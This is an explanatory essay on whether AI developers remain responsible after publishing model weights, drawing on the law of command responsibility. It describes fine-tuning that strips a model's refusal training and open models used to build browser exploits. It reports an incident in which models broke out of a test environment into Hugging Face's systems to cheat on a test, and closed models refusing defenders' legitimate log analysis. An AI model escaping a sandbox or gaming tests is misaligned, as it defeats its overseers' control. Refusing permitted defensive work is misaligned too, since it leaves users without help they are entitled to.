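# Does an AI developer's responsibility end when model weights leave its control?

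## Model weights, forms of release and kinds of responsibility

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what an artificial intelligence (AI) model does. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can then run the model without the company's knowledge. Lawyers and philosophers have not settled whether the company that trained a published model, its developer, is still responsible for what other people do with it.

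Older bodies of law differ on whether responsibility requires control. The law of war crimes holds military and civilian superiors responsible for the crimes of people under their "effective control", meaning people whose crimes they had the material ability to prevent or punish. The rule does not cover a commander who never had that ability. A car maker has no control over a car it sold six years ago, but it may still have to pay if the brakes fail because of a fault that was there when the car left the factory. A developer that publishes weights has something in common with both, and whether its responsibility ends depends largely on which kind of responsibility is meant.

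### From remote access to open download

Weights determine how a model prioritises the different parts of its input (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). A large language model has hundreds of billions of them. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through the weights layer by layer, picks a likely next piece of text, and repeats. Running the model doesn't change the weights. It requires only the weights file, a program to do the arithmetic and chips with enough memory, so the user needs no contact with the developer.

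Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, which shifts the weights a little. It usually costs far less than the original training, because the model has already learned most of what the new task requires. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes. Somebody else might fine-tune the same model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, until it stops refusing them. This is possible because refusing is a learned behaviour stored in the weights, so anyone who can alter the weights can change it. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training by accident, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage. Any model made by altering another model's weights is a derivative.

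Developers release models in several ways. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorts the models in its database into unreleased models, those with API access, those with open weights for restricted use, and those with unrestricted open weights. With an API (application programming interface), the customer sends a request to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. With open weights, the customer downloads the model itself. A company can use both methods, as OpenAI does by offering GPT-5.5 through an API and publishing the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b. Under a restricted licence, the customer can download the weights but the terms limit how they may be used. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use, yet Chinese military projects allegedly used its models. Özcan and colleagues cite this case as a sign of how weak such terms are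 in practice.

"Open-weight" is also a narrower label than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This hardly matters for questions of control, since nobody needs the original training data to run or fine-tune a model.

Hosting companies also run open-weight models on their own servers and sell API access to them. To the customer, this looks much like buying from the developer, but the host, rather than the developer, can monitor for misuse or close an account.

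A developer that offers a model through an API can later release the weights for open download, but it cannot reverse that release. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that the US government had Anthropic's most powerful model switched off in June 2026. This was possible because the model ran on servers that Anthropic could reach. Some developers treat the time before publication as their last chance to act. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026 that its GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening.

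### A case with three actors

Suppose a developer offers a model through an API and publishes its weights on the same day. Some months later, a stranger downloads a copy, fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and posts the result online. Fourteen months after the release, a third person uses that altered copy to break into a company's network, steal its files and demand money to keep them private. The developer knows neither person. If the attacker had used the API, the developer might have noticed the pattern and closed the account. Because the attacker used a downloaded copy, the developer learns of the attack from the news, if at all.

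None of the steps is far-fetched. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. Open models can also now do some of the attacker's work. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026 researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings. But an attack on a browser is only one stage of a crime. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that the thief must also plant a website and get the victim to visit it. He had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if a highly cyber-capable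 closed model had leaked in April. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by that view but said he was nervous about it.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

Ask whether the developer is responsible for the extortion and people may hear four separate questions.

One kind of responsibility is a duty to prevent harm, which concerns what the developer should do now. A developer that has no means of stopping the attacker has no duty to stop him, because nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. This responsibility therefore shrinks as control shrinks. It need not disappear, because the developer can still publish a warning, help investigators recognise altered copies of its model, or hold back a more capable successor. The developer could also have done a great deal before release. If it had a duty to test carefully then and failed to, its later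 inability to stop the attacker does not excuse that failure.

Moral blame for a choice depends on what the person knew or should have known, and what reasons they had for making it. A man who drops a stone from a motorway bridge loses control of it the moment he opens his hand, and no one regards that as an excuse. On this view, any blame the developer deserves was fixed on the day of release and does not lessen with time. It may still be slight, because two other people made free choices between the release and the harm, one of them criminal, and the developer may have had good reasons to publish. A reckless release is also blameworthy even if it happens to hurt nobody.

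Because criminal liability carries punishment by the state, courts require more than a causal link between the accused and the harm. Someone who supplies a tool for another person's crime is usually guilty as an accomplice only if they knew of the crime or meant to help it. A developer that has never heard of the attacker falls far short of that standard. Superior responsibility is unusual because it punishes a failure to act, and the prosecution must prove that the accused had effective control over the people who committed the crime. Loss of control could therefore decide the matter by itself, more so than under any other kind of liability.

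Civil liability determines who pays for a loss. To recover its losses from the developer, the extorted company need not show that the developer intended harm. Carelessness can be enough, and the law on defective products sometimes does not require even that. A court can also divide damages among several defendants. In the running case, the attacker may be untraceable and the stranger who altered the model may have no money, which leaves the developer as the defendant most worth suing. Loss of control over the weights would be a weak defense by itself, since manufacturers lose control of nearly everything they sell. The developer would do better to argue that the release was careful by the standards of the time, or that a stranger's crime broke the causal chain between release and loss.

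A developer could therefore owe compensation without deserving punishment, or deserve blame at a time when nothing it could do would help.

### The dispute of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors were alarmed, and policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, as Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft hosts. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

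They conceded that once released, "the weights are beyond the original developer's control," and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they denied that open weights should therefore be prohibited. In their view, open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep competition alive, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. On safety, they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in a model they can examine. They added that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that when a few companies hold all the advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure.

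An incident that same month gave some support to the argument about defenders. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so the company used open models it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Such refusals are a disadvantage of closed models, though a closed developer could reduce it by vetting defenders and lifting the refusals for them.

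Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement for Anthropic, the one major AI laboratory that had not signed. He rejected a ban outright. He wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that forbidding legitimate American businesses to use Chinese ones would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be among those businesses. But he thought open weights potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones, because guardrails are hard to apply, usage is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights. He proposed mandatory testing before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last being the risk that the model itself pursues aims its makers did not intend). The requirement would cover all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt less capable ones. He said the testing would have to be global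 and include China to be effective.

Amodei and the signatories disagree most sharply over who gains from wide access. Amodei doubted that it necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy even in the best case. He wanted tests to settle such questions. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, replied that this position amounts to a ban under another name. That depends on what counts as passing. A very capable open model might fail every time if examiners judge it by what it can do once someone has removed its refusals, while the same model behind an API might pass.

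Both camps have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models. OpenAI and Google fit this division less neatly, because both signed even though most of what they offer is closed.

On 4 August the US government told AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). But nine days later it was reportedly preparing to include powerful ones in its voluntary testing scheme, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026). Mozilla says the government also debated a ban but decided against it.

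The signatories and Amodei argued about whether and when a developer may publish, but neither addressed who is responsible for the damage afterwards. Even if the developer's model in the running case had passed every test Amodei wants, the company would still have lost its files, and someone would still have to decide whether the developer owed the company anything.

### How far open models trail closed ones

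The stakes of a release depend partly on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones, and at the end of 2026 the gap is a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until a better open model appears, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Laboratories may also have stronger models that they have not released, in which case the true gap could be larger.

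The gap has not closed steadily. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026.

The lag is somewhat longer for hacking ability, which matters most for the extortion case. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the most cyber-capable open model it had tested, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of a closed model four months older. By October the best open model was GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index, though Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

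AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The lag can both strengthen and weaken the case for holding a developer responsible. A developer that publishes weights today can usually draw on several months of experience with closed models of similar ability, including how people tried to misuse them, which makes it harder to claim that misuse came as a surprise. But by the time of an attack fourteen months after release, newer and more capable open models will probably be available. The developer can then argue that the attacker would have managed just as well without its model, and that the marginal risk, meaning the risk its release added to what people could already do, was small.

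## The effective-control test in the law of superior responsibility

Under superior responsibility, a general can go to prison for knowingly letting his soldiers murder prisoners, even if he never ordered the murders. Judges have had to decide how much power over the soldiers he must have and when he must have it. Most of their answers come from two courts in The Hague. The United Nations set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in 1993 to try crimes from the Yugoslav wars. The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a permanent court governed by a 1998 treaty, the Rome Statute.

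### What a prosecutor must prove

Article 28 of the Rome Statute has one rule for military commanders, including people who effectively act as commanders, and another for all other superiors. Under the military rule, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, a commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his "effective command and control, or effective authority and control". The prosecution must also prove that he knew the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and that he did not take "all necessary and reasonable measures" in his power to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer the matter to authorities who could investigate and prosecute.

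Convicting a civilian superior requires more proof of what he knew than convicting a military commander. According to CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, an entry in a University of Nottingham legal database, a civilian must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A colonel who never asks why villagers are fleeing his troops may be guilty because he should have known, but a mayor whose police are driving villagers out is guilty only if he knew or chose to ignore clear information. The crimes must also concern activities within the civilian's effective responsibility and control, so the rule would not normally cover what employees do in their private lives.

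In March 2016, ICC trial judges convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba in the court's first conviction under Article 28. Bemba was a Congolese politician who led an armed movement, the MLC. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president fight a rebellion, and some of them murdered, raped and pillaged. The judges refused to presume that a commander knows what his troops do. They would infer knowledge from indirect evidence only if it was the only reasonable conclusion, and the evidence had to concern Bemba himself, not just what the public or his colleagues knew. But they did not require a commander to know the perpetrators' names or the details of every crime.

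The judges took "necessary" measures to be those suited to carrying out the duty, and "reasonable" measures to be those within the commander's material power. The extent of the accused's power therefore determines both whether he counts as a superior and how much he had to do. A commander who does everything required of him is not guilty even if the crimes still happen. But one who could have prevented a crime and did nothing cannot make up for it by punishing the soldiers afterwards.

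### Why influence is not enough

The ICTY settled the meaning of effective control in a case about Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Bosnian Serb detainees in 1992. According to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, the trial judges acquitted one of the accused, Zejnil Delalić, because he lacked sufficient command and control over the camp and its guards. The prosecution appealed, arguing that the ability to influence the perpetrators should be enough.

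In February 2001 the appeal judges rejected that argument. They required "material abilities to prevent subordinate offences or to punish subordinate offenders", according to *Effective control v. substantial influence*, an entry in the IRMCT's case-law database. Substantial influence was not enough unless it gave the accused those abilities. The chain between superior and perpetrator could be indirect, as long as the superior had them.

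They reasoned that state practice and earlier judgments did not support a wider rule. The limit also makes sense in principle, because people can be blamed for failing to act only if they could have acted. A respected politician may be able to talk soldiers out of a massacre, but if they ignore him, he cannot stop them or have them arrested.

Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, was in roughly that position. His trial judges found that he had "tremendous influence and power" in central Bosnia and sometimes gave orders in military matters. But he was outside the formal command structure, and the judges concluded that he lacked effective control, in passages that the Case Matrix Network has collected. They still convicted him for his own part in the crimes. Lack of effective control rules out only superior responsibility. Other grounds for conviction, such as aiding and abetting, depend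 on what the accused did and knew.

The ICC judges in Bemba's trial adopted the same threshold in slightly different words. A commander has effective control if he has the material ability to prevent or repress the crimes or to submit the matter to the competent authorities. Almost anyone can report a crime, so the rule also requires hierarchy. The commander must stand above the perpetrators in a formal or informal chain of command, although any number of ranks may lie between them. Because Article 28 uses the terms "forces" and "subordinates", whether software or customers could ever count as either is a separate question.

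### Ten signs of control

Nobody can observe a "material ability" directly, so judges infer it from what a commander could do and did. Paragraph 188 of the ICC trial judgment lists ten signs:

1. his official position and the tasks he actually carried out;
2. his power to give orders, including orders to fight;
3. his capacity to secure obedience, judged partly by whether people obeyed;
4. his capacity to place units under a different commander or otherwise change the command structure;
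5. his power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members of the force, and to open investigations;
6. his authority to send troops into action and to withdraw them at any time;
7. his own access to, and control over, the means of war, such as weapons and communication equipment;
8. his control over money;
9. his capacity to negotiate or deal with outsiders on the group's behalf;
10. whether he represents the movement's ideology and has a public profile.

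These signs are matters of evidence, and the legal test remains the ability to prevent, repress or report. A formal appointment, for instance, is neither necessary nor sufficient. ICC (2009), the pre-trial decision that sent Bemba to trial, contained a shorter list, and the trial judges added the last four signs.

Some signs of effective control prove more than others. A commander who can recall a battalion or dismiss a violent officer can stop a crime by doing so. Speaking for the movement on the radio does not stop crimes, although it may suggest that the speaker has other powers. The case against Bemba rested on stronger signs, as the trial judges found that he had the final say in decisions, controlled the MLC's funding, could set up inquiries and courts-martial, and gave the order that brought the troops home.

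The trial judges named three facts that count against control: someone else has exclusive authority over the forces, the forces disregard the accused's orders, and the chain of command is weak or has stopped working.

### The different test in the Nicaragua case

International lawyers also use the term "effective control" in a test for the responsibility of states. Nicaragua sued the United States before the International Court of Justice. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and the court had to decide whether the United States was responsible for their abuses. In 1986 the court held that it would be responsible only if it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place, and that paying and training the contras did not amount to such control. The court did find the United States responsible for its own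 conduct, including laying mines in Nicaraguan waters.

Under the Nicaragua test, whether an armed group's act counts as the act of a state depends on whether the state directed the particular operation. In superior responsibility, effective control means the ability to prevent or punish a crime, which a commander can have without directing anything. If soldiers loot a village while their general is asleep, he may have effective control over them in this sense even though he had no part in the operation. The consequences also differ, since a state may owe reparations and a general may go to prison.

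A third test, "overall control", is looser. The ICC trial judges used it to decide when a foreign state's ties to an armed group turn a civil war into an international one. A state meets it by helping to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as financing, training or equipping the group. The Čelebići appeal dealt with both that issue and Delalić's command. According to the ICTY summary read out in court, the trial judges had found the Bosnian conflict international because the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. That finding had no bearing on who controlled the guards at the camp.

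### What a distant commander must do

The trial judges sentenced Bemba to eighteen years, but in June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two (ICC, 2018). The majority found that some of the crimes lay outside the charges and that, for the others, the trial judges had not established that he failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. These findings were enough to end the case, so the majority did not rule on his argument that he had lacked effective control.

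The majority began from the principle that a commander cannot be blamed for failing to do what he had no power to do. A court must therefore consider which measures were open to him at the time, though he need not have used every one. He may weigh advantages and disadvantages, take account of military operations, and choose the least disruptive measure that he can reasonably expect to work. The majority also warned against hindsight. Judges must identify concrete steps that a reasonably diligent commander in his position would have taken, not just compare a list of crimes with a list of things he might have done.

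Bemba had set up an inquiry and a commission, addressed his troops, and written to the United Nations representative in the Central African Republic and to the president of a human rights federation. Some soldiers had also gone before a court-martial. The trial judges considered these measures inadequate and thought he mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image. The appeal majority replied that a wish to protect an army's reputation does not make a measure less necessary or reasonable. It also held that a commander is not to blame for an inquiry's defects unless they were serious, he knew of them, and he had the practical means and the authority to correct them.

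Distance was central to the ICC majority's reasoning. Bemba was a "remote commander" whose troops were fighting in a foreign country, and his investigators needed local help to find their way around and talk to witnesses. The majority accepted that he could still investigate, but faulted the trial judges for paying too little attention to these difficulties when they decided what he should have done. It also faulted them for never estimating how many crimes the troops committed, reasoning that measures too weak to stop five hundred crimes might still have been enough to deal with twenty.

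The acquittal drew strong criticism. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* pointed out that the trial judges had closely considered Bemba's location when they examined his control, and had found that he could act despite it. A contribution to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question*, an online debate about the court's law, argued that the majority had applied a low standard, although the words "all" and "necessary" call for a high one. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. Their *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański* (2018) argued that the majority had shown too little deference to the trial judges, who had heard 77 witnesses and admitted 733 items of evidence.

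These are serious objections to the result, particularly since Bemba could set up courts-martial and bring the whole force home, but they are weaker objections to the principle. The majority held only that a court has to work out what a commander at that distance could have done, not that distance frees him of his duties. On that approach, a partial loss of power reduces what a superior must do, and his duty ends only when the loss is complete.

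### Whether the failure must cause the crime

Article 28 makes a commander responsible for his forces' crimes "as a result of his or her failure to exercise control properly", a phrase with no counterpart in the ICTY's statute. The ICC judges who confirmed the charges in 2009 took the phrase to require a causal link between the failure and the crimes.

A causal requirement is hard to apply to a commander's duty to punish, because failing to punish a murder cannot have caused it. ICTY judges had rejected the requirement for this reason. The ICC judges instead confined it to the duty to prevent crimes, and added that leaving one crime unpunished can make the next more likely. They required only that the commander's failure had increased the risk of the crimes, because nobody can establish with certainty that they would not have happened under a better commander.

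The ICC judges at Bemba's trial agreed that there must be some personal connection between the accused and the crimes. They said that proof that proper control would have prevented the crimes would certainly be enough, but that the law required less, and they did not settle how much less. One of the three, Steiner (2016), likewise held in *Separate Opinion of Steiner* that the words "as a result of" require a link between the failure and the crimes. A comment on ICC Forum defends the opposite reading, that the phrase means the commander becomes criminally responsible as a result of his failure, whether or not it affected what the soldiers did.

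The Bemba appeal did not settle whether superior responsibility requires causation. Sadat (2018), in *Leila Sadat on Bemba Gombo reversal*, reported that two of the five judges required it, two did not, and the fifth had yet to publish his reasons. She concluded that the law was still unclear. *New court, same division*, a journal article on the case, also found that the judges still disagreed about causation, the degree of knowledge required and the nature of the doctrine.

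The dispute matters for anyone who has lost control. If an increased risk is enough to show causation, a prosecutor might try to link an earlier mistake, such as poor training or a crime left unpunished, to crimes committed much later. The prosecutor must still prove that the accused had effective control at the relevant time, because a causal link, however loose, is required in addition to control.

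### Control at the time of the crime

The leading decision on timing concerns Amir Kubura, who became acting commander of a Bosnian army brigade on 1 April 1993. Prosecutors charged him over crimes that the brigade's soldiers had allegedly committed before then, including killings at Dusina in January. They argued that once he took over, he knew or had reason to know of the crimes and had a duty to punish the men responsible. They did not suggest that he could have prevented the crimes.

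The ICTY's appeal judges dismissed that part of the case by three votes to two in *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal Challenging Jurisdiction in Relation to Command Responsibility* (2003), usually known as the Hadžihasanović decision after Kubura's co-accused. The tribunal could apply only rules that were clearly part of customary international law when the events took place. The majority found no state practice that made a commander liable for crimes committed before his arrival, and several texts suggested that he was not liable. Article 28 and a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions both refer to crimes that subordinates are committing or about to commit, which suggested to the majority that the superior must already be in charge. The majority accepted that preventing crimes and punishing them are separate duties, but held that each is "coterminous with the commander's tenure".

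Judges Shahabuddeen and Hunt dissented. They thought the existing principle covered a new commander who learns of unpunished crimes and does nothing, so convicting him would only apply an old rule to new facts. The majority called the question difficult and conceded that reasonable people could disagree about it, but objected that the dissenters had not found one military manual, judgment or scholarly work that explicitly stated such a rule. It reasoned that any doubt about the law had to be resolved in favour of the accused.

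The decision leaves a gap when command changes hands. If soldiers kill prisoners on the last evening of a colonel's command and he learns of it only after he has left, he can no longer punish them. His successor can punish them but was not their commander at the time of the killings. Both could therefore escape liability as superiors, even though the brigade always had a commander. The majority answered that a court may not stretch a criminal rule to fill such a gap, which is a sound reason for acquitting Kubura but leaves the gap in place.

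The ICC reached much the same position from its own statute. In its 2009 decision, the court required a suspect to have effective control by the time his forces were about to commit the crimes. The judges relied on the statute's phrase about failing to exercise control properly, since nobody can improperly exercise control he does not yet have. They noted a minority view among ICTY judges, which a trial chamber of the Special Court for Sierra Leone had adopted earlier that year. On that view, a superior must have control when he fails to use his powers, whether or not he had it at the time of the crime.

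Under the minority view, Kubura could have been tried, because he controlled the brigade when he allegedly failed to punish its members. The view could also cover a commander who ignored clear signs of a coming massacre and was dismissed the day before it took place. But it still requires control over the perpetrators at the time of the failure, so it does not cover someone who never commanded them.

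### Losing control and giving it away

None of these judgments lays down a separate rule for a superior who had control and then lost it, so his liability depends on the elements of superior responsibility. A superior who had control while his soldiers were committing crimes, knew about them and did nothing remains guilty even if he loses his command the following week. If he lost control before there was any prospect of a crime, Article 28 does not make him liable as a superior for what the soldiers did later. The difficult cases are those in which a commander is losing control as the danger grows. He must use the power he has left, and the ICC trial judges mentioned postponing operations, suspending violent subordinates, and insisting that a higher authority act at once.

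General Tomoyuki Yamashita's case is the classic example of lost control. He took command of Japanese forces in the Philippines in October 1944, less than two weeks before American troops landed. During the fighting, his communications collapsed and Japanese troops killed many thousands of civilians and prisoners. He was charged with failing to control his troops, not with ordering the killings. An American military commission sentenced him to death, and in February 1946 the US Supreme Court refused to intervene.

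The Supreme Court's majority wrote that a commander must take appropriate measures "within his power" to restrain his troops, a passage the ICTY quoted in 2003. Those words limit the duty to what a commander can do, but the majority did not examine how much Yamashita could still do. It saw its task as deciding whether the commission had authority to try him and whether the charge described a violation of the law of war, and it left the evidence to the commission.

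In a famous dissent, Justice Frank Murphy argued that American forces had set out to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his men, and that the United States was now condemning him for disorder it had done much to create. He also objected that the charge did not allege that Yamashita had known of the atrocities. Justice Wiley Rutledge dissented too, mainly because he thought the trial was unfair.

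Today's law is closer to Murphy's dissent. A prosecutor would have to prove that Yamashita could still prevent, repress or report the crimes, and that he knew or should have known of them. Disobeyed orders and a broken chain of command would count in his favour. He could still be convicted on some charges, because he might have controlled some units but not others. Naval troops did much of the killing in Manila, for example, and his lawyers argued that he had only limited authority over them. The ICC trial judges similarly held that taking part in a joint operation does not give a commander control over every unit involved.

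Yamashita lost control of his troops largely because of the enemy. A commander might also lose control through neglect, by letting discipline decay until his soldiers stop obeying him. Such a commander deserves more blame than Yamashita, and judges could convict him for any crimes he could have stopped or punished before he lost control. But for crimes that nobody foresaw until he had lost his authority, the ICC's timing rule protects him just as it protects a commander who did nothing wrong.

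A superior may also claim to have given up control while still having it. Bemba's lawyers argued that he had handed his troops over to the Central African authorities and no longer controlled them. The ICC trial judges answered that control need not be exclusive. Two commanders can have it over the same soldiers at the same time, depending on what each can actually do. A formal transfer therefore does not end the first commander's control if he can still discipline the soldiers or call them back.

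Suppose instead that a general gives an ally complete control of a battalion and has no reason to expect crimes. If its soldiers murder civilians six months later, any superior responsibility would likely fall on the ally. The general would be in a much worse legal position if he knew on the day of the transfer that the soldiers were preparing a massacre, because he would have failed to prevent it while he still could. He gave up control by choice in both examples, so the legal difference comes from what he knew and how near the crimes were. Neither Bemba nor Kubura had given up control to avoid liability, so the courts did not have to decide whether a commander who does that should be treated more harshly than one who loses control by accident.

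## Can a test made for commanders apply to AI developers?

Superior responsibility requires a superior and a subordinate, so a court applying it to an AI developer would first have to decide who or what the subordinate is. It might be the model, which carries out instructions and may do something terrible in the process, or the person using the model. In the extortion case, the developer would be the superior of either the altered copy or the attacker.

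The extortion case could not go to the ICC because stealing files for ransom is not a crime under the Rome Statute. The court also tries only people, so the defendant would have to be an executive, not the company. A more realistic test would be a militia that used an open-weight model to attack hospital networks during a war. The fact that the attack happened online would not be an obstacle, since the ICC prosecutor's office issued a policy in December 2025 affirming that the statute applies fully to conduct in cyberspace, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

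Lawyers have turned to the doctrine because other forms of criminal liability may not apply to anyone when a machine causes harm that no human intended. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that every existing theory of secondary liability fails in these cases because the system's autonomous action makes the human's link to the harm too remote. Superior responsibility looks more promising because it punishes a failure to act and, for military commanders, can be based on what they should have known.

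### The model as a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020) that a commander's relationship with an autonomous cyber weapon "resembles and replicates" his relationship with his soldiers. They use the term for programs that can choose and attack targets without a human directing each step. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz facility. Nobody could communicate with the worm once it was inside because the facility's network had no connection to the internet.

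Soldiers make their own decisions, but within an organised system of orders, training, supervision and correction. Buchan and Tsagourias think that soldiers are subordinates because of this system, and that a weapon can operate within one too. A commander can give the weapon a task, monitor it, change its instructions, replace it or withdraw it, though by technical means. Buchan and Tsagourias therefore think that most of the ICC's ten signs of control also apply to weapons.

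They think a program that attacks only listed targets, reports in real time and has an off switch is probably under effective control. They are less sure about one that acts too fast for anyone to intervene, or that works inside a closed network as Stuxnet did. The commander's duty to control the weapon continues after he launches it. But if the weapon pursues a goal outside the framework of command, he no longer has effective control and command responsibility cannot arise. A weapon that carries out an order in an unexpected way is still within that framework.

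That distinction would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's models carried out to try to cheat on a test. The models may still have been pursuing their assigned task by forbidden means, or they may have left the framework of command altogether. If they had left it, their escape would protect OpenAI's managers from this form of liability, an odd result for a doctrine meant to encourage supervision.

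Buchan and Tsagourias expressly exclude manufacturers and developers. They would treat a programmer as a commander only in very exceptional circumstances, when he makes the final programming decisions and in effect shares command with the officer running the operation. Everyone else involved in making the weapon may be liable under other rules, such as tort law, but has no command over the weapon and no link to the particular crimes. A developer that runs a model behind an API can watch the model and switch it off, which are powers an arms manufacturer lacks. But it doesn't choose the targets or set the aims of the operation, and in their account those decisions are a large part of what separates a commander from a programmer.

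### Control over a tool and control over people

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison between autonomous weapons and subordinates. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control, and she reads this as a relationship between individuals. Armies decide where to send their weapons and when to withdraw or replace them, but that control doesn't make a howitzer a subordinate. Soldiers' training also presupposes common sense and a basic morality, and the threat of punishment can deter them when training fails, whereas an autonomous weapon lacks that morality and doesn't fear punishment.

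The argument about training may be weaker for current language models than for the weapons Spadaro had in mind, because developers train these models to apply general rules to new situations. Her argument about punishment is harder to rebut. Punishing crimes is part of a commander's duty, and a commander cannot punish a program. Effective control means the ability to carry out that duty, so Spadaro concludes that a commander cannot have it over a machine.

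Buchan and Tsagourias had anticipated part of this. The ICC's trial judges read "repress" broadly to include restraining and holding back, so a commander might repress a weapon's crimes by patching its code or taking it out of service. The ICC's definition of effective control also joins the abilities to prevent, repress and refer crimes with "or". Spadaro's inference from the inability to punish is therefore open to challenge, though it is odd to describe correcting a fault as repressing a crime.

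A deeper difficulty is that a commander is responsible only if a subordinate commits a crime, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a weapon might have knowledge in the statute's sense, because it can register that its action will destroy a target. They prefer a second answer, that for this purpose a subordinate commits a crime by doing the prohibited act, whatever his state of mind. For example, a soldier who kills civilians while severely mentally ill may escape conviction, but his commander could still be guilty of failing to stop him. They add that a commander has to intervene before a crime is complete, when nobody can yet prove all its elements.

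Spadaro replies that such an excuse is an exception for someone who could normally be guilty, whereas a machine never can be. Dropping the mental element would mean convicting superiors for something close to negligence, even when no human subordinate had done wrong. She thinks this would violate the principle of no punishment without fault and strengthen an existing complaint that the doctrine makes commanders answer for crimes far worse than their own failures.

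Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, largely agrees with her. He imagines a general who deploys an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has previously mistaken civilians for combatants. The weapon mistakes a school for an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers. Coco finds it unclear whether superior responsibility would apply, because the weapon is not a legal person and has no criminal intent. The general may well be guilty in some other way, but if superior responsibility is hard to apply even in such a strong case, there is good reason to think that the law today does not treat a model as a subordinate.

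Spadaro and Coco both leave room for superiors to be responsible for the people who build or use the system. If an engineer deliberately prepared a model for a militia's attacks on civilians, his manager might be liable for knowingly letting it happen. Spadaro adds that a court would first have to attribute a war crime to the engineer, which requires intent, a causal link and a connection to an armed conflict. Superior responsibility can thus apply between managers and staff at an AI company, even if the model itself is only a tool.

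### Customers and downloaders

Treating users as the subordinates avoids the problem with machines, because users can form criminal intent and go to prison. But users don't serve under the developer. An API customer buys a service and may stop using it at any time. The terms of use are conditions of the service. If the customer breaks them, the developer can close the account, but it cannot order the customer to do anything, reassign him or put him before a disciplinary board.

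The best argument for treating an API developer as a superior is that the developer can close a customer's account, which resembles dismissing a soldier and may well stop an attack. But a banned customer can go to another supplier, whereas a dismissed soldier loses his place in the force. Buchan and Tsagourias also point out that control in one particular instance is not the effective command and control that the law requires. A developer may therefore be able to prevent a crime without being the criminal's superior.

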